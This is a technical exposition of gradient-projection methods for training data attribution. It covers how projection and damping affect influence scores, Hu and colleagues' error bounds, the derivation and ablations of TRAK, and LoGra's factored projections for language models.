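A two-parameter example shows the failure. Let F have curvature 1 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second, and let g and g' both equal (0, 1). The true undamped score is 1/0.01 = 100. Projecting onto one dimension with P = (1, 1) turns both gradients into the number 1, so their dot product is still exactly right. But PFPᵀ is 1 + 0.01 = 1.01, so the projected score is 1/1.01 ≈ 0.99. The score is too small because the projection adds the flat direction's curvature to the steep direction's much larger one.

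Drawing another projection doesn't help. With entries of ±1, the only other possibility, apart from an overall change of sign, is (1, −1), which also gives 0.99, so the average over any number of such projections is 0.99 too.

The value 0.99 is also what the unprojected formula gives with damping of λ = 1. This equivalence holds more generally. In *Asymptotics of the Sketched Pseudoinverse*, LeJeune, Patil and colleagues (2022) prove that a projected inverse, mapped back to the original space, behaves in the limit of large matrices like the full inverse with a different damping constant μ:

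Pᵀ(PFPᵀ + λI)⁻¹P ≃ (F + μI)⁻¹.

The symbol ≃ means that the two sides give the same scores in the limit for fixed gradients chosen independently of P. Any particular projection also adds random fluctuations. The shift from λ to μ is systematic, so averaging over projections does not remove it.

### Damping and the effective dimension

Explicit damping makes the requirement on m much weaker. With λ > 0, the relevant quantity is the effective dimension

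d_λ = Σⱼ λⱼ / (λⱼ + λ),

where the λⱼ are the eigenvalues of F. A direction whose curvature is far above λ counts as nearly 1, a direction far below λ as nearly 0, and one with curvature equal to λ as one half.

Suppose the eigenvalues are 1/j² for j from 1 to 5,000. The rank is 5,000, but with λ = 0.0001 the effective dimension is only about 155. Increasing λ a hundredfold lowers it to about 15, and reducing λ a hundredfold raises it to about 1,370. If the eigenvalues continued in the same pattern to j = 1,000,000, the rank would be a million, but the effective dimension at λ = 0.0001 would be just over 156.

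Hu and colleagues prove that if m is at least a constant times (d_λ + ln(1/δ))/ε², then with probability at least 1 − δ,

| projected score − exact score | ≤ ε √(gᵀF⁻¹g) √(g'ᵀF⁻¹g')

for all g and g' in the range of F at once. Here F⁻¹ stands for the pseudoinverse, which inverts F within its range, and "exact score" means the damped but unprojected one.

The proof begins by writing g as F^{1/2}y and g' as F^{1/2}y', where F^{1/2} is the matrix square root of F. Some algebra then puts both scores in the same form:

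exact score = y'ᵀ F(F + λI)⁻¹ y,

projected score = y'ᵀ G(G + λI)⁻¹ y, where G = F^{1/2}PᵀPF^{1/2}.

If PᵀP were the identity, G would equal F. For any curvature matrix A, A(A + λI)⁻¹ = I − λ(A + λI)⁻¹, so the difference between the scores depends only on the difference between (G + λI)⁻¹ and (F + λI)⁻¹. It is therefore enough to show that G + λI and F + λI agree to within a factor of 1 ± ε/2 in every direction.

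Damping makes this much easier than showing that G and F themselves agree. If the projection tripled the curvature in a direction where it was λ/100, the total including λ would change by only 2%. The projection therefore needs to preserve curvature accurately only in directions where it is not small compared with λ.

To count those directions, Hu and colleagues scale each one by √(λⱼ/(λⱼ + λ)), which is close to 1 for steep directions and close to 0 for flat ones. They need the projection to preserve the scaled matrix to within an error of ε/2. This is the same problem as estimating a covariance matrix from m random samples, one for each row of P. The number of samples needed depends on the sum of the squared scaling factors, which is d_λ, rather than on the number of nonzero factors, which is the rank.

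The inverse then changes by at most ε/λ. The factor of λ in the identity cancels the 1/λ, leaving an error of at most ε‖y‖‖y'‖. Since ‖y‖² = gᵀF⁻¹g, this is the stated bound.

Hu and colleagues also prove a lower bound for Gaussian projections. For some curvature matrices, if m is much smaller than d_λ/ε², some gradients have an error of order ε with constant probability. The dependence on the effective dimension therefore cannot be improved in general, though a particular network may do better than the worst case.

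### How much the guarantee promises

The theorem bounds the error of a damped score relative to undamped scores, which can be much larger. In the earlier two-parameter case, now with λ = 1, the exact damped score is 1/(0.01 + 1) ≈ 0.99 and the projected score is 1/(1.01 + 1) ≈ 0.50. The projection cuts the score in half, but the theorem's normalised error is only 0.5%, because the difference of 0.49 is divided by the undamped score of 100.

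If a gradient lies along a single eigenvector, its undamped score with itself is (λⱼ + λ)/λⱼ times its damped score. A normalised error of ε therefore allows a relative error of up to ε(λⱼ + λ)/λⱼ in the damped score. This bound is about ε when the curvature λⱼ is well above λ. When λⱼ is λ/100, as in the toy case, the bound is 101ε, so guaranteeing a relative error of 10% would need ε ≈ 0.001 and an m of about a million times d_λ. The theorem's guarantee is therefore very weak for gradients that lie mostly in flat directions.

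The harm from discarding flat directions depends on how much they contribute to the scores of interest. It is small if the aim is to approximate the damped influence function with a small normalised error. However, Hu and colleagues point out that recent work suggests these directions may be important for predicting actual leave-one-out effects.

Another limitation is the size of m, which had to be between 10 and 100 times d_λ in Hu and colleagues' experiments. For the 1/j² eigenvalues with λ = 0.0001, this means between 1,550 and 15,500 dimensions. The upper end is about three times the rank of 5,000, at which a Gaussian projection would already reproduce the undamped scores exactly. Projection saves much more for a large dataset whose eigenvalues fall quickly. If the pattern continued to a million examples, the rank would be a million, but 15,500 dimensions would still be enough by this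 rule.

### Queries outside the span of the training gradients

The guarantee covers only gradients in the range of F. If F is the empirical Fisher, every training gradient is in that range, but the gradient of a new query generally also has a component orthogonal to it. That component adds nothing to the exact influence score for any training example, because (F + λI)⁻¹ only rescales it, leaving it orthogonal to every training gradient.

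A projection mixes directions that the exact score keeps separate. Suppose F has curvature 1 in the first direction and 0 in the second, the training gradient is (1, 0), and the query gradient is (0, 1). The exact score is zero. With λ = 1 and P = (1, 1), both gradients become the number 1, and the projected score is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The training example gets the same score with itself, so the projected score cannot distinguish this unrelated query from a copy of the example. Hu and colleagues call this error leakage.

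With P = (1, −1), the leaked score is −0.5, so the error averages to zero over the two projections. Averaging over independent projections can therefore reduce leakage, but it can't undo the extra damping.

Hu and colleagues bound the leakage for k queries at once. If m is at least a constant times (r + ln(k/δ))/ε², where r is the rank of F, the leaked score is at most

ε ‖g‖ ‖g'⊥‖ (1/λ + 2‖F‖/λ²),

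where g'⊥ is the part of the query gradient outside the range and ‖F‖ is the largest eigenvalue of F. More queries add only a logarithmic term. But the rank is back in the requirement, and the last factor can be enormous. With ‖F‖ = 1 and λ = 0.0001, it is about 200 million. The bound correctly shows that leakage shrinks like 1/√m, but it is far too loose for choosing m in practice.

### Factored projections

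K-FAC approximates a linear layer's curvature matrix as A ⊗ S, and the projection can have the same structure, P = P_A ⊗ P_S. P_A reduces the input activations to m_A entries and P_S reduces the output gradients to m_S entries, so the total projection dimension is m = m_A·m_S. This projection takes much less computation than one without the structure, but it is less accurate for the same m.

If two single-token gradients have the same output gradient but orthogonal activations, the full gradients are orthogonal. When all these vectors have length 1, a projection with independent entries and m = 4,096 would give their dot product an error of about 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016. Projecting activations and output gradients separately, with m_A = m_S = 64, also gives 4,096 dimensions in total, but only the activation projection P_A can separate the two gradients. The error is then about 1/√64 = 0.125, eight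 times as large.

Hu and colleagues extend their theorem to this case. Each factor needs a dimension proportional to its own effective dimension divided by ε², so the total dimension grows as 1/ε⁴. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes sixteen times as many dimensions, rather than four times as many. Without damping, m_A must be at least the rank of A and m_S at least the rank of S, so their product must be at least the rank of F. The theorem covers plain K-FAC but not EK-FAC, which Hu and colleagues leave as an open problem because its corrected eigenvalues break the Kronecker structure that the proof uses.

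### The most faithful damping is not the most accurate

Hu and colleagues tested the theory on logistic regression and a small neural network, both trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, and on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-2, a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Each setting had 5,000 training examples and 500 test examples, so the rank of the empirical Fisher was at most 5,000. They repeated each measurement with five random projections.

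The eigenvalues fell quickly in all three settings, which made the effective dimension d_λ much smaller than the rank for moderate λ. The 95th percentile of the normalised error over pairs of gradients began to fall as the theory predicts once m was on the order of d_λ. The contribution from leakage also shrank quickly as m grew, despite the weak bound. The models were small, and the experiments do not show how fast the eigenvalues fall in a large language model.

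Increasing λ reduces the normalised error partly because the exact and projected scores both shrink towards zero, while the undamped scores in the denominator stay the same. In the first two-parameter case, λ = 100 gives an exact score of 0.0100 and a projected score of 0.0099, so the relative error is 1% and the normalised error is about one in a million. But the curvature then has almost no effect on the score, which is roughly the dot product of the gradients divided by 100.

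Hu and colleagues used LDS to measure how well attribution scores predict the results of retraining, and found that an intermediate damping value λ typically worked best. With too little damping, the flattest directions dominate the scores, and with too much, the scores lose the information in the curvature matrix. Choosing λ to minimise the projection error would give too large a value. The projected scores would closely match the unprojected ones, but the unprojected scores would themselves predict retraining poorly.

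Hu and colleagues therefore recommend tuning λ first, by fixing a large m, trying many values of λ on a small validation set, and keeping the one with the highest LDS or the best result on the task the scores are for. They then recommend holding λ at that value and increasing m until it is 10 to 100 times d_λ.

### Why a larger projection can lower the LDS

Fixing λ first matters because the best λ depends on m. Park and colleagues had noticed that in TRAK, which uses no damping by default, increasing m beyond a certain point made the LDS worse, even though a larger projection preserves more information.

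Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, attribute the drop to poorly tuned damping. They varied the projection dimension m and the damping λ together and measured LDS with 50 retrained models. At m = 8,192, TRAK scored poorly with little damping, but with well-chosen damping it scored higher than at smaller m. The choice of λ also mattered more at larger m, both for TRAK and for LoGra, a method that uses factored projections. Damping matters without projection too. For influence functions computed with an iterative solver, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS in one setting.

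Their explanation is that the projected curvature matrix gets closer to singular as m increases. In the extreme case, 5,000 training gradients projected to 8,192 dimensions give a matrix with at least 3,192 zero eigenvalues, so it has no inverse without damping.

The equivalence that LeJeune and colleagues proved suggests why the problem starts earlier. For projections with independent entries, the damping μ that the projected inverse effectively uses is the solution of

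λ = μ (1 − d_μ/m),

where d_μ is the effective dimension at μ. Without explicit damping and with m below the rank, μ is the value at which the effective dimension equals m. For the 1/j² eigenvalues, a projection to 500 dimensions acts like damping of about 0.000009, and a projection to 2,000 dimensions like damping of about 0.0000004. Quadrupling m has reduced the damping by a factor of more than twenty. If the smaller projection happened to be near the best value, the larger one will be far below it, and LDS can fall even though the projection has become more faithful.

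Explicit damping reduces this dependence on m. With λ = 0.0001 and m = 155, equal to the effective dimension d_λ, μ is about 0.00026. With m = 1,550, μ is about 0.00011, which is within roughly 10% of λ. This is another reason to make m at least ten times d_λ.

### Choosing the damping without retraining

Tuning λ by its LDS requires the very retraining that gradient-based methods are meant to avoid. Wang and colleagues propose a way to choose λ from the trained model alone. For each query gradient g', they compute

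t_k = g'ᵀ (F + λI)⁻ᵏ F g'  for k = 1, 2, 3,

and from these the ratio ξ = t₂ / √(t₁t₃). They average ξ over a set of queries and choose the λ for which the average is closest to 0.5.

The ratio ξ always lies between 0 and 1. It equals the mean of the inverse weights 1/(λⱼ + λ) divided by their root mean square, with both averages taken over the directions that the query uses. When λ is very large, the weights are nearly equal, so ξ is close to 1 and the score is almost a plain dot product. As λ gets smaller, a few flat directions receive much larger weights than the rest, and ξ falls. A value of 0.5 is a compromise between these extremes.

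Wang and colleagues derived the ratio ξ from a condition under which increasing λ is certain to raise a measure closely related to LDS. The full condition compares ξ with a second quantity that, unlike ξ, requires retraining, so the cutoff of 0.5 is based on experiments rather than the proof. Cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well, because ξ changes steeply with λ around that point.

The rule for choosing the damping λ was tested in six settings, from logistic regression on MNIST to a transformer trained on piano music, with projection dimensions of 512 or 4,096 in all but one. The selected λ gave a much higher LDS than no damping and was often close to the best value. This was also true for TRAK, although the rule was derived for a slightly different score. A simpler alternative, setting λ to a fixed quantile of the eigenvalues, did not work consistently.

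The rule could replace the search over λ in the first stage of the procedure that Hu and colleagues recommend. But one would compute ξ from projected gradients, so its value already includes the damping that the projection adds. A λ chosen at a small projection dimension m may be too low for a larger one, so it is safer to recompute ξ when m changes.

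## TRAK: projected gradients averaged over several models

TRAK randomly projects the gradients of an ensemble of trained models, computes influence scores from each model, and averages the results. The name stands for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel, where the "after kernel" is the matrix of dot products between the examples' gradients at the end of training. Park and colleagues derived the score by approximating the network as a logistic regression, for which statisticians have had a good leave-one-out formula since 1981.

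### From a classifier to a logistic regression

Let p be the probability that a classifier gives to the correct class. TRAK uses the log-odds of that class as the model output:

f = log( p / (1 − p) ).

Solving for p gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so the cross-entropy loss −log p equals log(1 + e^(−f)). This is the loss of a logistic regression on an example with label +1. The identity is exact for any number of classes, so a 1,000-class ImageNet classifier becomes a single binary problem. An earlier approach splits a problem with c classes into c² binary problems, which would mean a million for ImageNet.

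The output f is still a complicated function of the parameters, so the next step replaces it with a linear approximation around the trained parameters θ*:

f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*)ᵀ(θ − θ*).

The logistic regression now uses each example's gradient ∇f in place of its input features and adds a constant. Here ∇f is the gradient of the log-odds, whereas the earlier formulas used the gradient of the loss.

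The log-odds suit a linear approximation better than the loss does. When p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the log-odds increase by 2.4, and a further rise to 0.999 adds another 2.3. The loss falls by 0.095 in the first case and by only 0.009 in the second, because it levels off near zero. For other kinds of model, Park and colleagues add up several log-odds. CLIP, for example, learns to match images with captions, so they add the log-odds of picking the right caption for an image to the log-odds of picking the right image for a caption.

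The linear approximation works only if retraining on somewhat different data would leave the gradients much the same. It does not model the early phase of training, when a network's features change quickly. Park and colleagues suggest this may explain part of TRAK's remaining error.

### The Newton step and the terms TRAK drops

In an ordinary logistic regression where every label is +1, let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs xᵢ, pᵢ the predicted probability of the correct label for example i, and R the diagonal matrix with entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The Hessian of the summed loss is XᵀRX. The loss gradient of example i is −(1 − pᵢ)xᵢ, and these gradients sum to zero at the optimum.

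Deleting example i therefore leaves a slope of (1 − pᵢ)xᵢ, as in the derivation of the influence function. The difference is that the Newton step now uses the Hessian of the remaining data, which is XᵀRX minus pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ. A standard identity for inverting a matrix after such a change gives the predicted drop in the output for a query with input x:

xᵀ(XᵀRX)⁻¹xᵢ (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ),  where hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢᵀ(XᵀRX)⁻¹xᵢ.

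Here hᵢ is the example's leverage. The denominator accounts for the curvature lost when the example is deleted. If hᵢ is one half, the predicted effect of deletion is twice what the influence function gives.

TRAK replaces each input with a projected gradient φᵢ = P∇f(zᵢ), then drops both R and the denominator. The scores of all n training examples for a query z are

φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q.

The vector φ(z) is the projected gradient of the query output and has m entries. Each of the n rows of Φ is the projected gradient of one training example, so ΦᵀΦ is only m × m. Q is diagonal with entries 1 − pᵢ. The score for training example i is φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ(1 − pᵢ). A positive score means the example helped, since removing it should lower the log-odds of the correct answer.

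The factor 1 − pᵢ measures how strongly the example still affects the parameters. Other things being equal, an image whose correct class the model assigns probability 0.999 gets a hundredth of the weight of one whose correct class is assigned 0.9.

### A compressed Gauss–Newton matrix

TRAK's formula has the same structure as the projected influence function, so it uses second-order information even though it doesn't require computing a Hessian. Wang and colleagues show that ∇f(zᵢ)(1 − pᵢ) is the negative gradient of the example's loss, so the vectors on either side of the inverse are the usual query and training gradients. They also show that ΦᵀRΦ/n is the projected Gauss–Newton matrix. TRAK's ΦᵀΦ is the same matrix, up to the constant n, with every weight pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) set to 1.

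Park and colleagues say that their single-model score can be derived as an influence function with the Gauss–Newton approximation. With two classes, the approximation uses the usual Gauss–Newton matrix. With more classes, it uses a narrower version that treats the log-odds of the correct class as the network's only output, instead of using the scores of all the classes.

The weights determine how much each example contributes to the curvature. The empirical Fisher uses gradients of the loss, so it weights the same outer products ∇f∇fᵀ by (1 − p)².

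| Probability of the correct class | Gauss–Newton weight | Empirical Fisher weight | TRAK weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1 |

In TRAK, an example the model classifies with near certainty adds as much curvature as an uncertain one if their gradients have the same length.

To see what the inverse does, suppose that k identical training examples and the query all have the same projected gradient, of length a, and that no other training example has a component in that direction. The curvature in that direction is ka², so each copy scores a²(1 − p)/(ka²) = (1 − p)/k. The copies' scores therefore add up to 1 − p, regardless of k or a. A plain dot product would give each copy a²(1 − p), regardless of k.

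The projection rests on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma and an argument about training. Under gradient descent with very small steps, changes in the linearised model's outputs depend on the gradients only through their dot products. If projection preserves these dot products accurately enough, a model with projected gradients should train in almost the same way. But the earlier two-parameter example showed that even when the dot products are accurate, the score can be inaccurate once the formula inverts the matrix.

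Park and colleagues argue that the Gauss–Newton form makes explicit damping unnecessary, beyond the regularisation that the projection already supplies. If λ is added anyway, its effect depends on how the implementation scales its matrices. TRAK's published algorithm draws the entries of P with variance 1 and sums over examples, while the formulas in the previous section use variance 1/m and an average. Multiplying P by a constant doesn't change the undamped score, but with damping, TRAK's scaling needs a λ that is mn times larger for the same effect, which is a billion times larger for 50,000 images and m = 20,000.

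### Averaging and thresholding

To reduce seed noise, TRAK trains M models, each on its own random subset of the data, and combines them as

[ (1/M) Σⱼ φⱼ(z)ᵀ(ΦⱼᵀΦⱼ)⁻¹Φⱼᵀ ] · [ (1/M) Σⱼ Qⱼ ],

where j runs over the models. Each model also gets a new random projection. Averaging therefore reduces the random errors of projection along with the seed noise.

The formula averages Q separately from the rest, which changes how much each model counts. Suppose that half the models trained on an image and give its class a probability of 0.99, while the other half never saw the image and give it 0.5. Averaging the complete scores would weight the two halves by one minus the probability, or 0.01 and 0.5, so the models that never saw the image would get 98% of the weight. Averaging Q first multiplies every model's remaining term by the same factor, 0.255.

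The random subsets bring the score closer to what datamodels estimate. The Newton formula approximates the effect of leaving an example out of one training set, and averaging that effect over many random subsets gives approximately the difference in means that Feldman and Zhang used. Park and colleagues also wanted the subsets to help with duplicated examples, since one copy will often be in a subset without the other. The published algorithm only partly follows this reasoning, because it computes Φⱼ over all n examples, including those that model j was not trained on, so the missing copy still counts in the curvature matrix. Strictly, each model should score only the examples in its own subset, but scoring all of them gave marginally better results.

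The last step is soft-thresholding, which moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount t, stopping at zero. With t = 1, the scores 4, 1, 0 and −2 become 3, 0, 0 and −1. The reasoning is the same as for the LASSO penalty in datamodels.

Thresholding helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on the two-class tasks. For ImageNet, Park and colleagues kept 1,000 nonzero scores per query because each class has about 1,300 training images. For CIFAR-10, when the ensemble had at least 20 models, they chose the number by cross-validation on those models. Each model was trained on a known random subset of the training data, so the models' outputs can be used for a small LDS test without further training.

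### Projecting without storing the matrix

A matrix that projects a gradient over 300 million weights to 1,024 dimensions has about 307 billion entries. At four bytes each, they take up 1.2 TB, far more than a GPU's memory. One can generate the matrix in blocks and discard each after use, but the GPU still has to write every entry to memory and read it back, which becomes the bottleneck.

Park and colleagues wrote a GPU program that never stores the entries of P. It generates each one as needed during the multiplication, sometimes more than once, and uses main memory only to read the gradients and write the results. Every training example and later query must use the same P, which a pseudo-random generator can reproduce from a saved seed. The program splits each gradient into about 100 pieces, projects them in parallel and adds up the results. It also reuses each random entry for all the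 gradients in a batch. On their hardware, this was more than 200 times faster than the block method, and projection dimensions of up to 80,000 added little to the running time.

The library that Park and colleagues released works in two passes. The first computes and saves features for the training set, one checkpoint at a time, and the second reloads each checkpoint to score the queries. The saved features form a gradient store that grows in proportion to the number of models. For CIFAR-10 with m = 20,000, the store takes 4 GB per model at four bytes per number, or 80 GB for 20 models. For ImageNet with m = 15,000, it takes about 78 GB per model, or nearly 8 TB for 100 models.

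### Which parts of the formula matter

Park and colleagues changed the formula one part at a time on CIFAR-2, the cat and dog images from CIFAR-10, using m = 2,000 and no thresholding.

| Version of the score | LDS |
|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.499 |
| With the leverage denominator | 0.499 |
| With the weights R | 0.403 |
| With both R and the denominator | 0.430 |
| Averaging each model's complete score | 0.416 |
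| Without the factor 1 − pᵢ | 0.391 |
| Without the inverse (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ | 0.056 |

Removing the inverse of the curvature matrix reduces the LDS by almost nine tenths, much more than any other change. The remaining method averages gradient dot products, and its LDS of 0.056 equals TracIn's on CIFAR-2 in the main comparison. TRAK's accuracy therefore depends on this small matrix as well as on projected gradients and ensembling.

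The derivation of TRAK describes R and the denominator as having little effect. The denominator does have little effect when R is absent. The leverages add up to at most m, so with 2,000 dimensions and 10,000 training images they average no more than 0.2, and dividing by 1 − hᵢ probably changes most scores by similar factors. But restoring R lowers the LDS by about a fifth, even though the Newton formula includes it. This is probably because a trained network is nearly certain about most of its training images. R then gives those images almost no weight, which would leave a matrix that depends on the few uncertain images and is close to singular. More damping might fix this, but the ablation did not vary it.

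Park and colleagues guessed that projecting to fewer dimensions acts as regularisation, which agrees with the earlier explanation that LDS falls at large m because the damping becomes too weak. They also found that the best m on CIFAR-2 was larger for bigger ensembles. This fits too, because a larger m gives noisier scores and averaging over more models removes more of the noise. In the main experiments, m was 4,000 for CIFAR-2 and QNLI, 15,000 for ImageNet and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. A good m for one ensemble size may not suit another, so using these values without the ensembles may well give worse scores than a smaller m would.

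### The 2023 comparison

Park and colleagues measured LDS with 100 random subsets, each half the size of the training set. They averaged over five models trained on each subset and reported the mean LDS over 2,000 queries. The models were ResNet-9 for CIFAR-10, a fine-tuned BERT for QNLI and ResNet-18 for ImageNet. Each cell gives the LDS, the number of models the method used and its running time on one A100 GPU, including training.

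| Dataset | TRAK | Datamodels | TracIn | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20 models, 20 min) | 0.199 (5,000 models, 2,500 min) | 0.056 (20 models, 60 min) | 0.037 (1 model, 20,000 min) |
| QNLI | 0.416 (10 models, 640 min) | 0.344 (20,000 models, 176,000 min) | 0.077 (1 model, 284 min) | 0.114 (1 model, 18,000 min) |
| ImageNet | 0.188 (100 models, 2,920 min) | 0.145 (30,000 models, 525,000 min) | 0.008 (1 model, 76 min) | 0.037 (20 models, over 100,000 min) |

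On ImageNet, TRAK took about two days of GPU time and the datamodels took a year. TRAK had a higher LDS than the datamodels on all three datasets while using between 125 and 275 times less computation. No other method in the table that needed at most a hundred models had an LDS above 0.12.

The scores are still modest in absolute terms, partly because of seed noise in the test. If Vary and colleagues' noise ratios apply here, the 0.271 on CIFAR-10 would be about 0.35 with noise-free outputs, while the 0.416 on QNLI would hardly change. Enlarging the ensemble to 100 models raised TRAK's scores to 0.413 on CIFAR-10 and 0.589 on QNLI.

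### Was TRAK's lead due to projection?

The table compares TRAK with a weak version of influence functions, so it is limited evidence that projection beats explicit curvature. That version used LiSSA, the iterative solver that Koh and Liang used in 2017, which runs thousands of steps to apply the inverse Hessian for each query. The times in the table are extrapolated from 50 to 100 queries. Park and colleagues computed gradients only for the last layer, because the solver diverged or ran out of memory when they included more layers. On CIFAR-10 and QNLI, they also used a single model.

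Another of their experiments shows how much the choice of layers matters. They ran TRAK with 100 models on features from the penultimate layer, which is equivalent to using only the last layer's gradients:

| Dataset | All layers | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.516 | 0.198 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.413 | 0.120 |
| QNLI | 0.589 | 0.195 |

Park and colleagues note that last-layer TRAK is almost the same as the influence function they tested, which also reached about 0.19 on QNLI. Much of TRAK's lead therefore came from using every layer and averaging over models. Projection made it practical to use every layer, but an influence function that compressed the curvature in another way could use every layer too. They tested one faster variant of the influence function, which approximates the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, and it predicted the results of retraining poorly. They did not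 include EK-FAC in the comparison.

It is fairer to compare the methods using one model each. On CIFAR-2, single-model TRAK had an LDS of 0.096, still higher than every earlier gradient-based method that Park and colleagues tried, including TracIn averaged over 100 models. This lead is far smaller than the full ensemble's LDS of 0.499 would suggest. Neither the ensemble nor the inverse achieves a high score alone, as an ensemble without the inverse reaches only 0.056.

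The comparison with datamodels also depends on the number of models trained. By the earlier formula, an estimate from 5,000 models can detect effects no smaller than about 0.057 standard deviations, roughly six times the largest effect a typical CIFAR-10 image could have. The datamodel in the table therefore had too little data, and Park and colleagues say that methods based on retraining can outperform TRAK when they use more models. Datamodels are still preferable for the very few projects that can do hundreds of thousands of training runs.

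TRAK does not reproduce the datamodel's scores for individual examples particularly well either. On CIFAR-10, with 100 models, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the datamodel's over the training images with nonzero datamodel weights. For TracIn and influence functions, the correlation was at most 0.03. Noise in the datamodel weights must account for some of the disagreement, but a good LDS for sums of scores doesn't make each score reliable.

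TRAK had two further advantages in the LDS test. First, its threshold was tuned on retrained models, which gave it a little direct information about what LDS measures. This tuning cannot explain TRAK's lead on QNLI, where Park and colleagues found no benefit from thresholding. Second, TRAK's own models were trained on random halves of the data, like the models in the test. On CIFAR-2, scores computed from models trained on half the data were still predictive for models trained on three quarters of it, though less accurately.

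Removing the top-scoring examples from the full training set avoids both problems. Park and colleagues did this for a CLIP model trained on captioned photographs, retraining ten times for each of 100 image–caption pairs. Removing the 400 examples with the highest TRAK scores, less than 0.5% of the data, lowered the normalised similarity between image and caption by 0.36. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours in CLIP's own representation lowered it by 0.11, and removing the examples selected with TracIn had no significant effect. They also looked for small sets of CIFAR-10 training images whose removal makes the classifier misclassify a test image. TRAK with 100 models did about as well as datamodels fitted to 50,000 models.

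## Projecting a language model's gradients layer by layer

TRAK's GPU program avoids storing the projection matrix by generating its entries as needed, but a dense projection still takes too much computation and memory for a large language model. Projecting to 4,096 coordinates takes 4,096 multiplications for every weight in the model, more than the 1,500 or so (three per token) needed to compute the gradient of a 512-token sequence. The program also needs each example's full gradient in memory. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) reports that TRAK ran out of memory on billion-parameter models even with an 80 GB GPU.

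Projecting the gradient of only one layer takes less compute, but it changes the scores. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (Schioppa, 2024) compared one-layer dot products with full-gradient dot products for 4,096 pairs of examples on GPT-2. The correlation was 0.90 for the best layer, 0.38 for the sixth and 0.16 for the token embeddings. A projection for language models therefore has to cover all the layers without forming the full gradient, which the structure of linear layers makes possible.

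### The gradient of a linear layer

For a single token t, the weight gradient of a linear layer is the outer product that K-FAC also relies on, between the input activations aₜ and the output gradient δₜ. The layer uses the same weight matrix W at every token, so the contributions add up:

G = Σₜ δₜ aₜᵀ.

The forward pass computes aₜ and the backward pass computes δₜ, and together these factors determine the layer's gradient G. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a software library for attribution, uses either the factors or G, depending on which is more efficient for a given operation. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the factors take less space than G when the sequence is shorter than 2,048 tokens. They also give the exact dot product of two gradients, as the sum of (aₜ·a′ₛ)(δₜ·δ′ₛ) over all pairs of tokens. But for a 512-token sequence the factors still contain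 4.2 million numbers per layer, which is far too many for a gradient store.

Projecting the factors solves this. If P_A shortens the activations and P_S shortens the output gradients, then

P_S G P_Aᵀ = Σₜ (P_S δₜ)(P_A aₜ)ᵀ.

The right-hand side doesn't use the full gradient. The sum has to come last because summing the activations and the output gradients separately would lose the information about which activation occurred with which output gradient.

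Suppose we reduce the gradient of the 4,096 × 4,096 layer to 64 × 64. P_A and P_S each have 64 × 4,096 entries, or about 524,000 together. A dense projection of the same gradient to 4,096 coordinates has 4,096 × 16.8 million entries, or about 69 billion. For 512 tokens, projecting the factors and multiplying them takes about 270 million multiplications, while forming the full gradient takes 8.6 billion and the dense projection takes another 69 billion.

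### LoGra

Choe and colleagues introduced this factored projection under the name LoGra. They implement it by adding a term to each linear layer, which then computes

W a + P_Sᵀ B P_A a,

where B is a 64 × 64 matrix of zeros. The extra term has no effect on the model's outputs because B is zero. But the derivative of the loss with respect to B is exactly the projected gradient, so ordinary automatic differentiation computes it. Without B, this would be the architecture of LoRA, a common way to fine-tune large models by training only a few extra weights.

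For each layer, LoGra computes a curvature matrix by averaging ggᵀ over the projected gradients g. With 64 × 64 coordinates, this matrix has 16.8 million entries and is easy to invert. It includes the correlations between all the layer's projected coordinates, some of which EK-FAC ignores. Like EK-FAC, LoGra ignores correlations between layers.

P_A and P_S can have random entries, or their rows can come from principal component analysis (PCA). The PCA version uses the top 64 eigenvectors of each K-FAC factor, A and S. Choe and colleagues motivate it by rewriting the influence function with damping λ as a sum over the eigenvectors of the curvature matrix. If gradients have a mean square of λⱼ along eigenvector j, that direction typically has a weight of λⱼ/(λⱼ + λ) in the sum. Damping therefore almost removes the flat directions, and projecting onto the steepest directions removes them completely.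 This argument supports PCA better than random projection, which mixes steep and flat directions instead of selecting the steep ones.

PCA on the two factors, A and S, doesn't find the steepest directions exactly either. Each eigenvalue of A ⊗ S is the product of one eigenvalue from each factor. Suppose the jth eigenvalue of both factors is 1/j². Keeping the top 64 eigenvectors of each factor then keeps a direction with eigenvalue 1/(64² · 64²), about 1/17,000,000, but drops the direction that combines the first eigenvector of A with the 65th of S, whose eigenvalue is 1/4,225.

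Choe and colleagues tested accuracy on a small network for clothing images, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 on WikiText. They measured LDS, and they retrained the models after removing the top-ranked examples. They limited every method to one trained model, so TRAK ran without its ensemble. LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC but noticeably better than gradient dot products, similarity of internal representations and, on the image tasks, TRAK. LoGra with PCA projections beat LoGra with random projections on both image datasets but did relatively poorly on GPT-2. They suspect their K-FAC code was at fault, since it did not account for a transformer using the same weights at every token. They used random projections for the larger models.

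### How much faster LoGra is

LoGra was 6,500 times faster than EK-FAC in a test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a billion tokens of web text and one A100 GPU. EK-FAC scored 12.2 pairs of training and query sequences per second, and LoGra scored about 79,000 while using a fifth of the memory. When both handled four queries at a time, LoGra was 131 times faster. The rest of the speedup comes from LoGra comparing each batch of stored gradients with 256 queries at once.

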